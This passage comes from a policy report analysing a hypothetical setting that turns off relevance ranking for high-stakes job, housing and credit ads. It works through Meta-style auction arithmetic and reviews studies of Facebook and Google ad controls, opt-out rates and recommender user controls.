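| Feeling that the ads represented them | 4.10 | 2.77 |

People clearly preferred their own ads, although they rated their interest in even those slightly below neutral. Their interest in individual ads meant for their partner was 16.9% higher at the end of the second week than before the swap, while their interest in their own ads hardly changed. Part of the preference for personalised ads may therefore come from familiarity. Participants probably kept seeing their usual ads on their phones, which would have weakened the effect of the swap.

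Interest also appeared to fall further among participants who were not white or not men, and Black participants had rated their own ads more highly than other participants rated theirs. The researchers cautioned that removing all targeting could be a mistake for some users. If personalised ads are better for people whom ordinary advertising overlooks, turning personalisation off could hurt some of the groups that miss out on job ads. But participants rated only the ads they saw, which were mostly for products, so the ratings cannot show which job ads never reached them.

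The swapped ads were also a poor substitute for unranked ads. They had passed through targeting and delivery for a different person, so someone in Ohio could have received ads for shops in Texas. A user who turned off relevance ranking for job ads would still see only vacancies whose employers had targeted people like them, and would keep the usual ranking for other ads.

Users might also worry that a platform would show them more ads if they were worth less to advertisers. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok, cites earlier research in which users who were more private received far more ads than those who were less private. A setting that affected only high-stakes ads would give a platform less reason to do this, because users who chose it would be worth just as much to every other advertiser.

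### Misleading ads

Meta's auction uses a quality score to penalise some bad ads. A switch could remove the click prediction and keep the quality score, so users would not lose this protection.

Click predictions can even help a misleading ad. Suppose a fake job ad promises $800 a day for working from home, and 4% of the people who see it would click. At $5 per click, those clicks are worth 0.20 in the auction. The genuine warehouse ad has a total value of 0.11 for user A, so the fake ad wins unless its quality score lowers its total value by more than 0.09. If the platform treated the two ads as equally likely to get a click, the fake ad would lose whenever its quality score was lower.

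*Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), a study of Facebook's ad controls, cites research showing that platforms still deliver clickbait and untrustworthy ads even though they take quality into account. It adds that many problematic ads use no targeting, which suggests that the delivery system rated them as relevant to the people who saw them. Moradi and colleagues also cite research that found substantially fewer fraud complaints after Apple restricted tracking. Having less personal data may have made it harder for fraudsters to find victims, although Apple's change affected much more than ranking.

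Keeping the quality score may preserve one source of the skew that audits still found under the reach goal.

### Clicks on news

Recent experiments with news indirectly support relevance ranking. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long test at Aftenposten, a large Norwegian newspaper. Some readers saw the usual ranking of articles, which was the same for everyone. For others, a prediction based on their past reading determined 20% of each article's score. Readers who saw the personalised ranking clicked more, scrolled less and spent longer on the articles they opened. They also read a wider variety of articles.

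Clicks are a better measure of benefit for news than for jobs. Someone who reads an article to the end has received most of what it offers, but someone who clicks on a job ad still has to apply and be chosen. A particular vacancy may also have no substitute, whereas a reader who misses one report of an election can read another. And unlike an article, a job can go to only one person, so someone who never sees the ad loses the chance to compete for it.

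A ranking method can also raise clicks in one place by drawing them from another. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 test at Google News in which a new method raised clicks on recommended articles by 30% without raising clicks on the site as a whole. Better ad ranking might bring one employer more applicants at the expense of others.

In the Norwegian test, a prediction that made up only a fifth of the score was enough to change what people read. This suggests that a platform could compromise by giving relevance a small weight for job ads instead of turning it off, as the 0-to-100 setting in the Berlin fellows' design would allow.

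### What these figures imply for the switch

The advertising experiments changed the data or how ads were selected, for ads of every kind. The switch would remove one prediction, and only for high-stakes ads shown to users who had relevance turned off. The harm to employers would depend heavily on how many users had it off.

Suppose an unranked user costs an employer 31% more per applicant than a ranked one, and the platform spends the same amount on each user. If t is the share of users with relevance off, the employer's average cost per applicant rises by:

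**1 / (1 − t + t/1.31) − 1**

| Share of users with relevance off | Rise in average cost per applicant |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 13.4% |
| 90% | 27.1% |

The 31% is a placeholder. It comes largely from online shops and measures the effect of losing purchase data, so the figure for job ads could be much higher or lower. But the calculation shows why an employer might hardly notice a setting that few people used, yet object strongly if relevance ranking were off by default. For comparison, the VRS raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by about 12% in tests.

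The effect is probably in the same direction for job ads. An employer whose ads reach people at random will pay more for each response, and users will find some of those ads less interesting. But the size of the fall in interest measured in the ad-swapping experiment does not apply here, because high-stakes ads are only a small part of what most people see. The findings on prices and vendor ratings do not apply either, because those have no direct equivalent for jobs.

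Meta also warns that advertisers will leave a platform that restricts advertising for one that does not. At a cost of 2%, few employers would have much reason to move, and a law covering all large platforms would leave them fewer alternatives.

None of the advertiser experiments measured what an ad is worth to someone who never sees it. Suppose an employer could spend $50 on a job ad in either of two ways. The first would bring in 15 men and 5 women, and the second 10 men and 10 women. Each applicant costs $2.50 either way, so the employer has no financial reason to prefer one, but the difference might matter a great deal to the five women who would apply only in the second case.

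Employers' costs still matter to those women, because an employer who finds advertising too expensive may advertise less, so fewer people of either sex will hear about the job. But a lower cost per click is weak evidence that the right people are seeing the ad. Meta acknowledges that platforms may not know which ads improve people's economic security, since most people take a job or rent a flat elsewhere.

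## What delivery without relevance predictions would look like

No platform appears to have built a switch that turns off relevance predictions for high-stakes ads, so the design below is hypothetical. It is based on an auction like Meta's, and its figures are illustrative unless a source is cited.

### What the setting has to turn off

In the original auction, Meta bid $5 per click for a warehouse job ad with a quality score of 0.01. The models predicted a 2% chance that user A would click and a 1% chance that user B would, so A saw the job ad and B saw a product ad that scored 0.08. The simplest switch would replace both predictions with the ad's average click rate of 1.5%. The job ad would then score 5 × 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.085, which beats the product ad's 0.08, so B would see the job ad too.

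This works only if the rest of the system also treats A and B alike. If any one part in this table still used predictions about B, B would miss the ad:

| Part that still uses predictions about B | Example | Job ad's score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | The system drops the ad before the auction because B rarely clicks on job ads | None |
| Estimated action rate | 1% instead of 1.5% | 5 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06 |
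| Automatic bid | $4 instead of $5 | 4 × 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.07 |
| Quality score | 0.002 instead of 0.01 | 5 × 0.015 + 0.002 = 0.077 |

Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's quality score varies from user to user. Audits found that an ad's content affected delivery even when the advertiser asked only for reach, so turning off click predictions alone might leave some skew. Giving each ad the same quality score for all users would avoid this problem and still penalise misleading ads.

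The shortlist is harder to replace. Meta (2024) says that this stage handles about a thousand times as many ads as the stages after it. If the platform picked 3,000 ads at random from 30 million, a given job ad would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the auction. A workable switch would need another rule, such as a separate list of every high-stakes ad whose targeting includes the user. A less personal shortlist is possible, because Meta's earlier systems could personalise this stage only slightly and relied on many fixed rules. Meta found this slow and difficult to scale, but a list of local job, housing and credit ads would be far shorter than one of all ads.

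With automatic bidding and relevance off, Meta would have to bid the same amount for every unranked user at a given moment, though it could still lower that bid during the day to make the budget last. If the bid fell below about $4.67, the job ad would score less than 0.08 for all unranked users at once. With relevance on, A would keep seeing the ad until the bid fell below $3.50. An employer with a small budget could therefore lose its whole unranked audience while still reaching people with high relevance predictions.

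### Competing with ads that keep their predictions

The switch would leave relevance on for product ads, so the job ad would have to compete with ads that still use predictions about each user. The outcome depends on how much the product ad is worth:

| Value of the product ad | Who sees the job ad with relevance on | Who sees it with relevance off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 for both users | A | A and B |
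| 0.08 for A, 0.09 for B | A | A |
| 0.09 for both users | A | Nobody |

If the product ad's value for B is 0.09, B still doesn't see the job ad. A retailer may be bidding more for B's attention, in which case the skew from competition remains after the switch. But the product ad's value also depends on a prediction. If B often buys trainers, the models will predict that B will click on an ad for them, which can raise that ad's value enough to outrank the job ad. If women click on more shopping ads than men do, a job ad could still lose the auction for more women than men, even though the platform no longer predicts anyone's interest in jobs.

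If the product ad is worth 0.09 to both users, turning off relevance predictions makes A lose the job ad without benefiting B. This is levelling down, the same fault critics found in the VRS.

An unranked ad is at a disadvantage even when it is worth more than a typical rival. Suppose 20 product ads compete for a slot, and the value of each to a particular user is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.03 and 0.09. Their average is 0.06, well below the job ad's 0.085. But the job ad wins only if all 20 are worth less than 0.085 to that user, and the chance of that is about 18%. With relevance on, the job ad would score 0.11 for A and win every time. The more ads a platform can tailor to a user, the less often an ad with an average score will win.

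High-stakes ads would therefore need some help competing with other ads in the auction. One option is to add a fixed amount to their scores. Adding 0.02 would raise the job ad's score to 0.105, enough to beat a product ad worth 0.09 for both users but not one worth 0.12. Imana and colleagues suggest changing the total value formula for high-stakes ads so that Meta shares the cost of the VRS with advertisers, and the same approach could support unranked ads.

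Reserving slots would protect the job ad from product ads, however valuable those were. If a platform reserved one slot in fifty for high-stakes ads, someone who saw 100 ads a day would see two high-stakes ads. The platform would lose revenue whenever a product advertiser would have paid more for the slot. It would also have to stop lenders from buying all the reserved slots, since a bank may be able to pay much more than an employer to reach the same person. Separate slots for jobs, housing and credit would prevent this.

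### What could replace the prediction

An average click rate is the easiest replacement to add to an existing auction, but a platform's past records can give the wrong average. If Meta has so far shown the warehouse ad only to people like A, the average in its records will be 2% instead of 1.5%. To find the true average, the platform would have to show the ad to a random sample of eligible people. A new ad has no record, so the platform might have to start with the average for similar ads.

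Averages also work badly for specialised jobs. Suppose one eligible person in twenty is a welder with a 3% chance of clicking on a welding job ad, and everyone else has a 0.1% chance. The average chance is 0.245%. At $5 per click and a quality score of 0.01, the ad scores about 0.022, so nobody who has turned relevance off sees it, including the welders. With relevance on, the ad would score 0.16 for each welder. To reach welders who had turned it off, the employer would have to bid nearly $29 per click.

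The platform could instead assume the same click rate for every high-stakes ad. The welding ad would then do as well as the warehouse ad at the same bid and quality score. But everyone in the same area would tend to see whichever ad had the highest score, until its budget ran out.

Choosing ads at random would spread showings more widely. Suppose 200 high-stakes ads are eligible for a user who has two reserved slots a day. Over 30 days, the user has about a 26% chance of seeing any given ad, or 30% if the platform never repeats one. Every eligible user has the same chance, whatever they clicked on before. The platform should count each vacancy once, or an employer could improve its odds by uploading ten copies of an ad.

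Showing ads at random would also let the platform compare how men and women respond to a job ad when neither group's past clicks have affected who sees it. If women clicked more often than the ranking model had predicted, the model would have been underestimating their interest.

Most randomly chosen ads will be useless to any one person, but a short question about what the user wants could fix much of that. If the user asks for warehouse work within ten miles and only 20 of the 200 ads fit, two slots a day would show them all in ten days. The platform could keep one of the two slots for ads outside the user's stated preferences, so that the user would still see some unexpected jobs.

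The audience for an ad could still be skewed, because stated preferences may differ between groups. If 20% of men and 10% of women ask for warehouse job ads, and there are as many men as women, two-thirds of the audience will be men. But every woman who asked for these ads would see them, whereas under a click model, a woman with a low predicted click rate might not, even if she wanted them.

The most promising of these rules seems to be a random choice among ads that fit the user's stated preferences, shown in reserved slots. It keeps most of the usefulness of relevance ranking without inferring what someone wants from unrelated behaviour. However, it requires people to state their preferences, and a platform would still need a rule for those who do not. Choosing at random from the whole local list for them would at least give them the same chances as one another.

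### A listing that anyone can search

A searchable listing would let people look for ads themselves instead of waiting for the platform to select them. Facebook built one for housing ads after its 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (2020), the final report of a review led by the civil rights leader Laura Murphy, dates the opening of the housing section of Facebook's Ad Library to December 4, 2019. The section covered homes for sale or rent, mortgages, and related services such as homeowners' insurance and appraisals. Anyone could search it, including people without a Facebook account or outside an ad's target audience.

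The sections for jobs and credit took longer. Social Media Today reported in December 2019 that Facebook would add them in early 2020, but the audit later gave the end of 2020 as the target. According to Austin, the library now covers all three categories.

*Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (Nagaraj Rao and Korolova, 2023) used job ads from the library to study how employers choose the people shown in their pictures. It found that some employers were already selectively picturing people in ways that could discriminate. It also describes data and search functions that platforms should provide but do not. Imana and colleagues used the library for their sample of political ads.

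This is evidence that the listing helps people who study ads, but it doesn't show whether people who need a job or a flat benefit. The audit's advertising chapter gives no figures for how many people search the library.

The original design would have been awkward for job hunting. According to the audit, people could search the housing section by the name of the Facebook page running an ad, or by the city or state it targeted. A renter would have to know the landlord's name or look through ads for a whole city. A useful list of job ads would let people search by occupation, pay and distance from home.

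Ads can also disappear before anyone finds them. Meta's *Ad Library tools* says ads shown in the EU stay in the library for a year after their last showing. Elsewhere, Meta promises to keep ended ads only if they concern social issues, elections or politics. An American employer's one-day job ad could therefore be gone the next morning, and someone who checked the listing once a week would have a one in seven chance of finding it. Keeping ads until the vacancy closes would help job seekers more than keeping them only while the employer is paying for showings.

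The platform could sort job ads by date or distance, because sorting them by predicted interest would bring back the ranking that the listing was meant to avoid. A listing mainly helps people who are already looking. To reach others, the platform could use a reserved slot to tell users that there are, for instance, fourteen new warehouse jobs nearby, with a link to all of them.

### When only some users turn relevance off

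Among users who turn relevance off, men and women could have the same chance of seeing a job ad, but the gap across the whole audience would also depend on how many people turned it off. Suppose an ad has a smaller skew than the earlier warehouse example, and 30% of eligible men and 15% of eligible women see it with relevance on. With relevance off, 22.5% of each group would see it, assuming that reserved slots or some other protection had removed the skew from competition.

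Let m be the share of men who turn relevance off and w the share of women. The percentage of men who see the ad falls to 30 − 7.5m, and the percentage of women rises to 15 + 7.5w. In percentage points:

**Gap = 15 − 7.5(m + w)**

| Who turns relevance off | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| 10% of men and 10% of women | 29.25% | 15.75% | 13.5 points |
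| 20% of women only | 30% | 16.5% | 13.5 points |
| 20% of men only | 28.5% | 15% | 13.5 points |
| Everyone | 22.5% | 22.5% | None |

If a tenth of men and a tenth of women turned off relevance ranking, nine-tenths of the gap between them in who sees a job ad would remain. More women see the ad only when women turn ranking off. When men do so, the gap narrows because fewer men see the ad. A regulator who looked only at the gap could mistake this for progress.

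The default would therefore matter a great deal. If relevance predictions were off by default and a tenth of each group turned them on, the gap would be only 1.5 points.

Even among women, some would lose by using the setting. Of 1,000 women who turned relevance off, about 150 would have seen the ad with ranking, and about 116 of those would now miss it. About 191 others would see it only because they had turned relevance off. The number of women who see the ad would rise by 75, but no woman could tell in advance whether she would gain or lose.

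The calculation also assumes that the women who use the setting have average chances of seeing the ad. If they are mostly job seekers whom the models already rate highly, they might have a 25% chance of seeing it with relevance ranking on, and turning relevance off would lower that to 22.5%. The setting would most help women who want the job but whose past behaviour gives the models little sign of it.

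A further assumption is that one person's choice does not affect what other people see, which fails when the advertising budget is fixed. Suppose 500 men and 500 women are eligible, each viewer sees the ad at most once, and the employer can pay for 225 showings, exactly enough to reach 30% of the men and 15% of the women. If 20% of the women then turn relevance off, the model implies 232.5 showings, 7.5 more than the budget covers. If the platform reduces everyone's chances in proportion, the women who left relevance on will see their chance of being shown the ad fall from 15% to about 14.5% because other women turned it off.

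The reverse can happen when men turn relevance off. If 20% of them do, the employer has money for another 7.5 showings. Spreading those in proportion would raise women's chances from 15% to about 15.5%. But ranked delivery would spend most of the spare money on men, and the gap would be about 14 points instead of 13.5.

Price differences between groups also affect how many people an ad can reach. If a thousand showings cost $8 for men and $10 for women, the original 225 showings cost $1.95, while showing the ad to 22.5% of each group would cost about $2.03. With the original budget, the ad could reach only about 21.7% of each group, even if everyone turned relevance off.

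### Mislabelled ads and scams

The setting would probably rely on the label that advertisers attach to high-stakes ads. That label already affects targeting. According to Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation, it generally fixes the target age range at 18 to 65 and over.

Some advertisers will leave the label off. According to the civil rights audit, Facebook uses automated detection and human review to catch them. Its checks have failed before. According to a 2019 Reuters report in Insurance Journal, ProPublica managed to buy discriminatory housing ads despite Facebook's claims that it was blocking them. If unranked delivery cost employers more per applicant, they would have another reason to avoid the label. A user who had turned relevance ranking off could not tell that the platform was still ranking an unlabelled job ad.

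Reserved slots would create the opposite temptation, to label ordinary ads as housing, job or credit ads. A shoe shop that kept losing ordinary auctions might present its ad as a job offer to get a reserved slot. Meta seems to check only for missing labels, so it might not notice a false one.

Automated checks might not be accurate enough by themselves. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 ads are high-stakes, and a detector finds 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,900 high-stakes ads and 980 others, so about a third of the flagged ads would not belong in the reserved slots. Human reviewers could check the 2,880 flagged ads instead of all 100,000.

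Scam ads could do better or worse without relevance predictions, depending on the replacement rule. Under the average-rate rule, a fake job ad with a 4% average click rate, a $5 bid and a quality score of 0.002 would score 0.202 for everyone with relevance off. That includes people who would never click on it and might not have seen it with relevance ranking on. If the platform instead assumed a 1.5% click rate for every job ad, the fake ad would score 0.077 and lose to the genuine warehouse ad at 0.085. But the scammer could win again by raising the bid to $6.

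Choosing ads at random would ignore both clicks and bids, so a fake ad would have the same chance of being shown as a genuine one. If 10 fakes joined the 200 genuine ads, a user with 60 showings a month would see a fake about three times. The platform could refuse ads whose quality score is below a minimum and verify advertisers before giving them reserved slots. It should also keep advertisers from targeting people who have turned relevance off, because many of them may be looking for work, which would make them valuable to scammers.

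### Combining the switch with the VRS

The VRS could address the competition that the switch leaves in place. When the product ad is worth 0.09 to B, raising the job ad's bid by 10% would bring its score to 5.50 × 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.0925, and B would see it. But the VRS raises or lowers bids based partly on a numerical summary of the person, so a ban on all predictions about individuals would turn off this correction too. A platform could allow predictions only for evening out the audience, though users would have to trust it not to use them to rank ads by relevance.

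The adjustments could have abrupt effects on unranked users, because the job ad has the same score for all of them. If the job ad were competing with a product ad that scored 0.08, cutting the bid for unranked men by 10% would lower its score from 0.085 to 0.0775, and none of those men would see it. Among ranked men, the same cut would exclude only those for whom the job ad had narrowly outscored the product ad.

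The switch could also prevent the VRS from detecting a continuing skew. In the take-up example, suppose 40% of men and 40% of women turn relevance off. The ad would then reach 27% of men and 18% of women, so women would make up 40% of its audience. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, that is just within the 10% variance limit in Meta's settlement, and the VRS might not need to adjust any bids. But among users who left relevance on, men would still be twice as likely as women to see the ad.

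Measuring the two sets of users separately would reveal this, but small numbers could make the results unreliable. If 1% of users turned relevance off, they would make up about 60 of the roughly 6,000 people Meta samples to estimate an ad's eligible audience. Meta would need to sample more of them or combine results from many ads.

If the VRS worked well enough that 22.5% of ranked men and 22.5% of ranked women saw the ad, turning relevance off would no longer raise women's chances as a group. It could still help a woman with a low predicted click rate, who would then have the same 22.5% chance as everyone else.

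## Whether ad and feed controls work, and who uses them

Because there is no relevance switch to test, the closest evidence comes from Facebook's and Google's existing ad settings, and from trials that gave people more control over the films, news or posts they saw.

### Facebook's "See less" setting

Facebook introduced the "See less" setting in 2021. When a user selects it for a topic in their ad preferences, Facebook promises to show them fewer ads about that topic and to stop advertisers from targeting them based on an interest in it. Castleman and Korolova tested the setting in early 2024 for *Why am I Still Seeing This*.

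They recruited 201 Facebook users, 110 of whom had young children and 91 of whom had dieted. The parents' topic was "Parenting" and the dieters' was "Body Weight Control". Participants sent in the ads they saw in three rounds about a week apart, up to 22 ads each. In the second round, 46 randomly chosen parents and 28 randomly chosen dieters marked "See less" for their topic, and the others changed nothing. The researchers scored each ad 1 if it was related to the topic, 0.5 if it was somewhat related and 0 if it was not. The table gives the average scores as percentages:

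| Topic and group | Before | A week after |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, changed nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, changed nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |

On both topics, people who used the setting fared better than those who did not, by 8.5 percentage points for parenting and 5.6 for weight control, but neither result was statistically significant. If the setting had no effect, differences at least as large as those tested would occur by chance 23% of the time for parenting and 13% for weight control. Each person supplied only seven ads in the last round, so a single ad could move their score by 14 points, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

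The study does show that the setting fell well short of what a user might expect. Dieters who asked for fewer weight-control ads ended up with three times the share they had started with, partly because the researchers had asked participants who saw no related ads to visit the websites of advertisers such as WeightWatchers, which share visitor data with Meta. This made the test demanding but realistic, since people who want fewer diet ads may still look at diet websites. The dieters' browsing seems to have affected their ads more than their request did.

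"See less" also seemed to work better for some people. Among participants who chose it for parenting, the share of parenting-related ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45, the group most likely to be new parents, but fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. The researchers found no such difference for weight control, and the parenting result was barely significant at their fairly lenient threshold after they corrected for multiple comparisons. If the pattern is real, the setting works least well for people whose age and sex already lead Meta's models to infer an interest in the topic, and a relevance switch would have to override that kind of inference.

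Castleman and Korolova suspect that the setting is out of date. It stops advertisers from selecting people by topic, but advertisers who use Meta's Advantage+ tools no longer have to select a topic, because Meta's models find the audience. Facebook's explanations of why users see its ads are consistent with this. Among ads for things that only local people could use, such as homes for sale or events in a particular town, 67% came with an explanation that mentioned only broad facts, such as the user's age or living in the United States. The researchers could not tell which ads had used Advantage+, so this evidence is circumstantial. Still, it suggests that the relevance switch would achieve little if it changed only what advertisers can select and not how the models find audiences.

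### Google's ad settings

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, tested Google with AdFisher, a program that simulates users with automated browsers. Across 21 experiments, 17,370 simulated users collected more than 600,000 ads.

In one experiment, simulated users visited dating websites, and half of them then removed dating from the interests listed on Google's settings page. As Google promised, those that removed the interest saw fewer ads containing words such as "dating" or "romance", 34 compared with 109 for those that kept it, out of just under 1,000 ads in each group. The same experiment with weight loss was inconclusive. Simulated users that removed the interest saw slightly more ads that mentioned fitness, 21 compared with 16. When the researchers repeated the test with a longer list of words, those that removed it saw fewer matching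 ads, 2 compared with 15. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The settings page also left out some of what was shaping the ads. After simulated users visited websites about substance abuse, 16% of the ads they saw were for one rehabilitation centre, but their settings pages listed no interests, so there was nothing for them to remove. The centre was probably advertising to people who had visited its own site.

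In another experiment, the researchers set half of the simulated users to male and half to female on the settings page, and sent all of them to employment websites. In May 2014, ads for a coaching service that promised jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the male users and 318 times to the female ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the ads appeared only 48 times, always to male users, and the overall difference between the two groups' ads was no longer significant. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible for the difference in May. Google has since stopped advertisers from targeting job ads by gender, but the result shows that users who fill in a settings page to get better ads may be giving the system the label that keeps them from seeing a job ad.

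The AdFisher team distinguished between a setting that changes ads in some way and one that changes them in the promised direction. The test for a relevance switch would be stricter. Once a person turns relevance off, their chance of seeing a job ad must no longer depend on their predicted response to it. A platform could check this with a fairly small trial. In the earlier example, turning relevance off raised women's chance of seeing a job ad from 15% to 22.5%. A trial of a single ad, with about 420 women with relevance on and 420 with it off, would detect a difference that large four times out of five.

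Outsiders would find it much harder because they cannot see who has turned relevance off. They would have to recruit volunteers and record their ads, as Castleman and Korolova did. Each participant in that study supplied 22 ads. If one ad in fifty were for housing, a job or credit, those 22 would include fewer than one such ad on average.

### What the existing settings cover

Apart from "See less", Meta has let users stop it from personalising ads with data about their activity on other companies' websites and apps. It has also let them see which advertisers reached them through an uploaded contact list. In 2022, My Ad Center replaced the Google page that AdFisher had tested. It lets people turn off personalised ads, ask for fewer ads about a topic or brand, and limit ads on a few sensitive subjects such as alcohol and gambling.

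None of these settings appears to treat housing, job or credit ads separately, and none does what the proposed switch would do. Asking to see less of a topic such as employment would, if the setting worked, reduce the number of job ads, but a job seeker wants a fairer selection of them. Turning off personalised ads on Google affects ads for shoes as much as ads for jobs, so a user who dislikes how job ads are ranked also has to give up personalised ranking they like for other products. Meta's setting for outside data still lets its models use what a person does on Facebook and Instagram.

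### Finding the setting

Even a control that worked perfectly would help only the people who found it. In *Less is Not More*, Im, Wang and colleagues studied how easily people find Facebook's ad settings. In August 2022, they gave 110 American Facebook users three tasks that each required finding a particular setting. Some participants used Facebook's ordinary pages, and others used a browser extension that added new links to the settings.

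For 90% of participants, the study was the first time they had seen the page where users choose to see less of a topic. To reach it, users had to click their profile picture, then go through five more menus and pages, or start from the explanation attached to an ad.

The hardest task was finding the list of advertisers that had used uploaded contact lists. On Facebook's ordinary pages, 22.7% of participants found it. A panel at the top of the feed with direct links to individual settings raised that to 63.6%. Each group had only 22 people, but the difference is large. A panel that linked only to the general settings pages helped less. In early trials, people overlooked the new buttons when they were white like the rest of Facebook, so the researchers made them blue.

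Of the 50 participants who clicked the control that stops Facebook from using data from other websites, five apparently turned the data use on by mistake, because they read "Not Allowed" as an instruction rather than the current state. A relevance switch would be easy to misread in the same way. A user might think "job ads: relevance off" meant they would get irrelevant job ads, or none.

These figures are probably better than they would be in ordinary use, since Im and colleagues told participants what to look for and paid them to do it. The study covered only desktop computers, and Facebook may have rearranged its settings since.

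Participants preferred links inside the ads to a panel at the top of the feed. That would be a good reason to put most ad settings there, but a job ad would be the wrong place for a relevance switch, because people whom the ranking models exclude from job ads would never see it. A panel in the feed, or a direct question to every user, would reach them too.

### How many people opt out

The best measurement of voluntary opt-outs in the United States comes from AdChoices, an icon that the advertising industry began placing on ads in 2010. People could click it to opt out of ads based on their browsing. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, examined records from an ad exchange and found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions went to users who had opted out. AdChoices stored the choice in a browser cookie, so clearing cookies erased it, and more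 people may have tried to opt out than the figure suggests. Even so, the figure is tiny compared with the large majorities who tell pollsters that they worry about online privacy.

Opt-outs were more common among technically skilled users and in states with lower incomes. Skill helps people find the setting, but people with less money may have more reason to want it, so it is hard to predict whether a voluntary switch would mainly serve people who are already advantaged.

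If users turned off relevance for job ads at the AdChoices rate, the gap between men and women across the whole audience would barely change. In the earlier example, where 30% of men and 15% of women saw an ad, it would shrink from 15 percentage points to 14.97.

Many more people refuse when a company has to ask them, as Apple's 2021 rule requires of iPhone apps that track people. Firms that measure app use report very different refusal rates, depending on whom they count, but they put them in the tens of per cent. Apple's prompt mentions tracking, which sounds unpleasant, and users lose nothing obvious by refusing. A prompt about job ads would have to explain a trade-off, so fewer people might turn relevance ranking off.

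*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings that people rarely use feed controls such as "see less often", and that these controls often fail when people do use them.

### How much the default decides

A simple calculation shows why the starting position matters so much. Let a be the share of users who would turn relevance off for job ads if someone asked them, and let s be the share who ever change such a setting without being asked. If people who want relevance on and people who want it off are equally likely to act, then:

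**Share with relevance off, if it starts on = a × s**

**Share with relevance off, if it starts off = 1 − (1 − a) × s**

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 1 − s. The difference that the default makes therefore depends only on how many people act, and not at all on what they want. Suppose 60% of users would choose to turn relevance off:

| Share who change settings unasked | Relevance off, if it starts on | Relevance off, if it starts off |
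|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 12% | 92% |
| Everyone | 60% | 60% |

When only 1% of people change settings, the other 99% keep the default. Making the switch easier to find helps, but even if a fifth of users made their own choice, the share with the setting on would still be 80 percentage points higher if it were on by default than if it were off.

People with strong views are more likely to act than people with weak ones, so the outcome under either default would be a little closer to what those with the strongest views want.

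Asking everyone gives the 60% directly, as long as people understand the question. It also avoids treating silence as consent, which is the weakness of both defaults. But the platform writes the question and has a financial interest in the answer. If its wording led a third of the users who would turn relevance off to leave it on, the result would fall from 60% to 40%, a bigger change than most improvements to the settings menu could make.

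### Whether people like having more control

Trials of recommender systems suggest that people enjoy control when it is in front of them. Carroll and colleagues built a film recommender that takes requests in ordinary language, such as "films with bad weather". A language model scores in advance how well films fit many kinds of request, and the researchers train a smaller, faster model to imitate those scores. The system combines the estimated fit with its usual prediction from the person's past ratings. The request affects both which films the system retrieves and how it ranks them, which avoids one of the problems with a switch that acts only on the auction.

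Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the system for eight minutes and spent another eight minutes with a version that offered only filters for genre and decade. They rated both on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
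| Share of recommended films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |
| Share they had already seen | 15% | 5% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in films marked as interesting. So people were happier with the recommendations even though they didn't pick out noticeably more films that they wanted to watch. Perhaps the films were better in ways that clicks don't capture, or perhaps people liked being in control. The study is too limited to establish which, because it had only 19 participants, all film enthusiasts and some of them known personally to the researchers. It also compared two kinds of control without testing either against a feed that had none.

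The researchers gave the user's request a weight of 0.995, so past ratings probably had very little influence on the results, but people were still satisfied. This is some support for choosing high-stakes ads, such as job ads, by what users ask for, though a user who only turned relevance off would not have asked for anything.

Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, tested a film recommender that used federated learning, in which each person's device trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting updates. For 53 days, 22 participants could switch between ordinary personalised recommendations and a mode in which 60% of the films came from a wider range of genres. They clicked on 65.37% of the recommendations in the personalised mode and 62.07% in the other.

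Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalisation when they have the choice, but their sample is too small to support that. The study logged 1,867 recommendations. Even if these divided evenly between the modes and every click were independent, the 3.3-point gap in click rates would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The click rates also don't show how often people chose each mode. The second mode was still 40% personalised, so relevance was far from off.

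The 22 participants changed their settings 248 times, about 11 times each, and rated their satisfaction with the system 3.93 out of 5 on average. They had volunteered for a study of a recommender with controls, so they were hardly typical. But the contrast with AdChoices suggests that people who leave settings alone elsewhere may not be indifferent. In this system the controls were in plain view, and changing them had an immediate visible effect. A relevance switch for job ads could be just as visible, but a user might wait weeks to notice any difference.

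### What people do with control over news

*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024), a trial of political news recommendations by Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, shows that people can use the same control in opposite directions. In late 2021, 102 Americans each voted for or against 30 recommended articles. Half could also use sliders to get more or less news on each of eleven topics and to shift the political slant of their news. The system took this half to the slider page after every five articles, because some people might never have opened it themselves.

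Among people whose recommendations began as strongly partisan, those with sliders moved towards milder articles, while those without sliders changed little. Among people who began with mild articles, those with sliders moved somewhat towards the extremes compared with those without. The political variety of the recommendations fell by about the same amount in both halves of the study. These subgroups had only about 17 people on each side, and most of the differences would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

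A control of this kind gives people more of what they want, which may be a narrow range. With job ads, it could satisfy most users and still leave men and women unequally represented in the audiences, because they may ask for different work.

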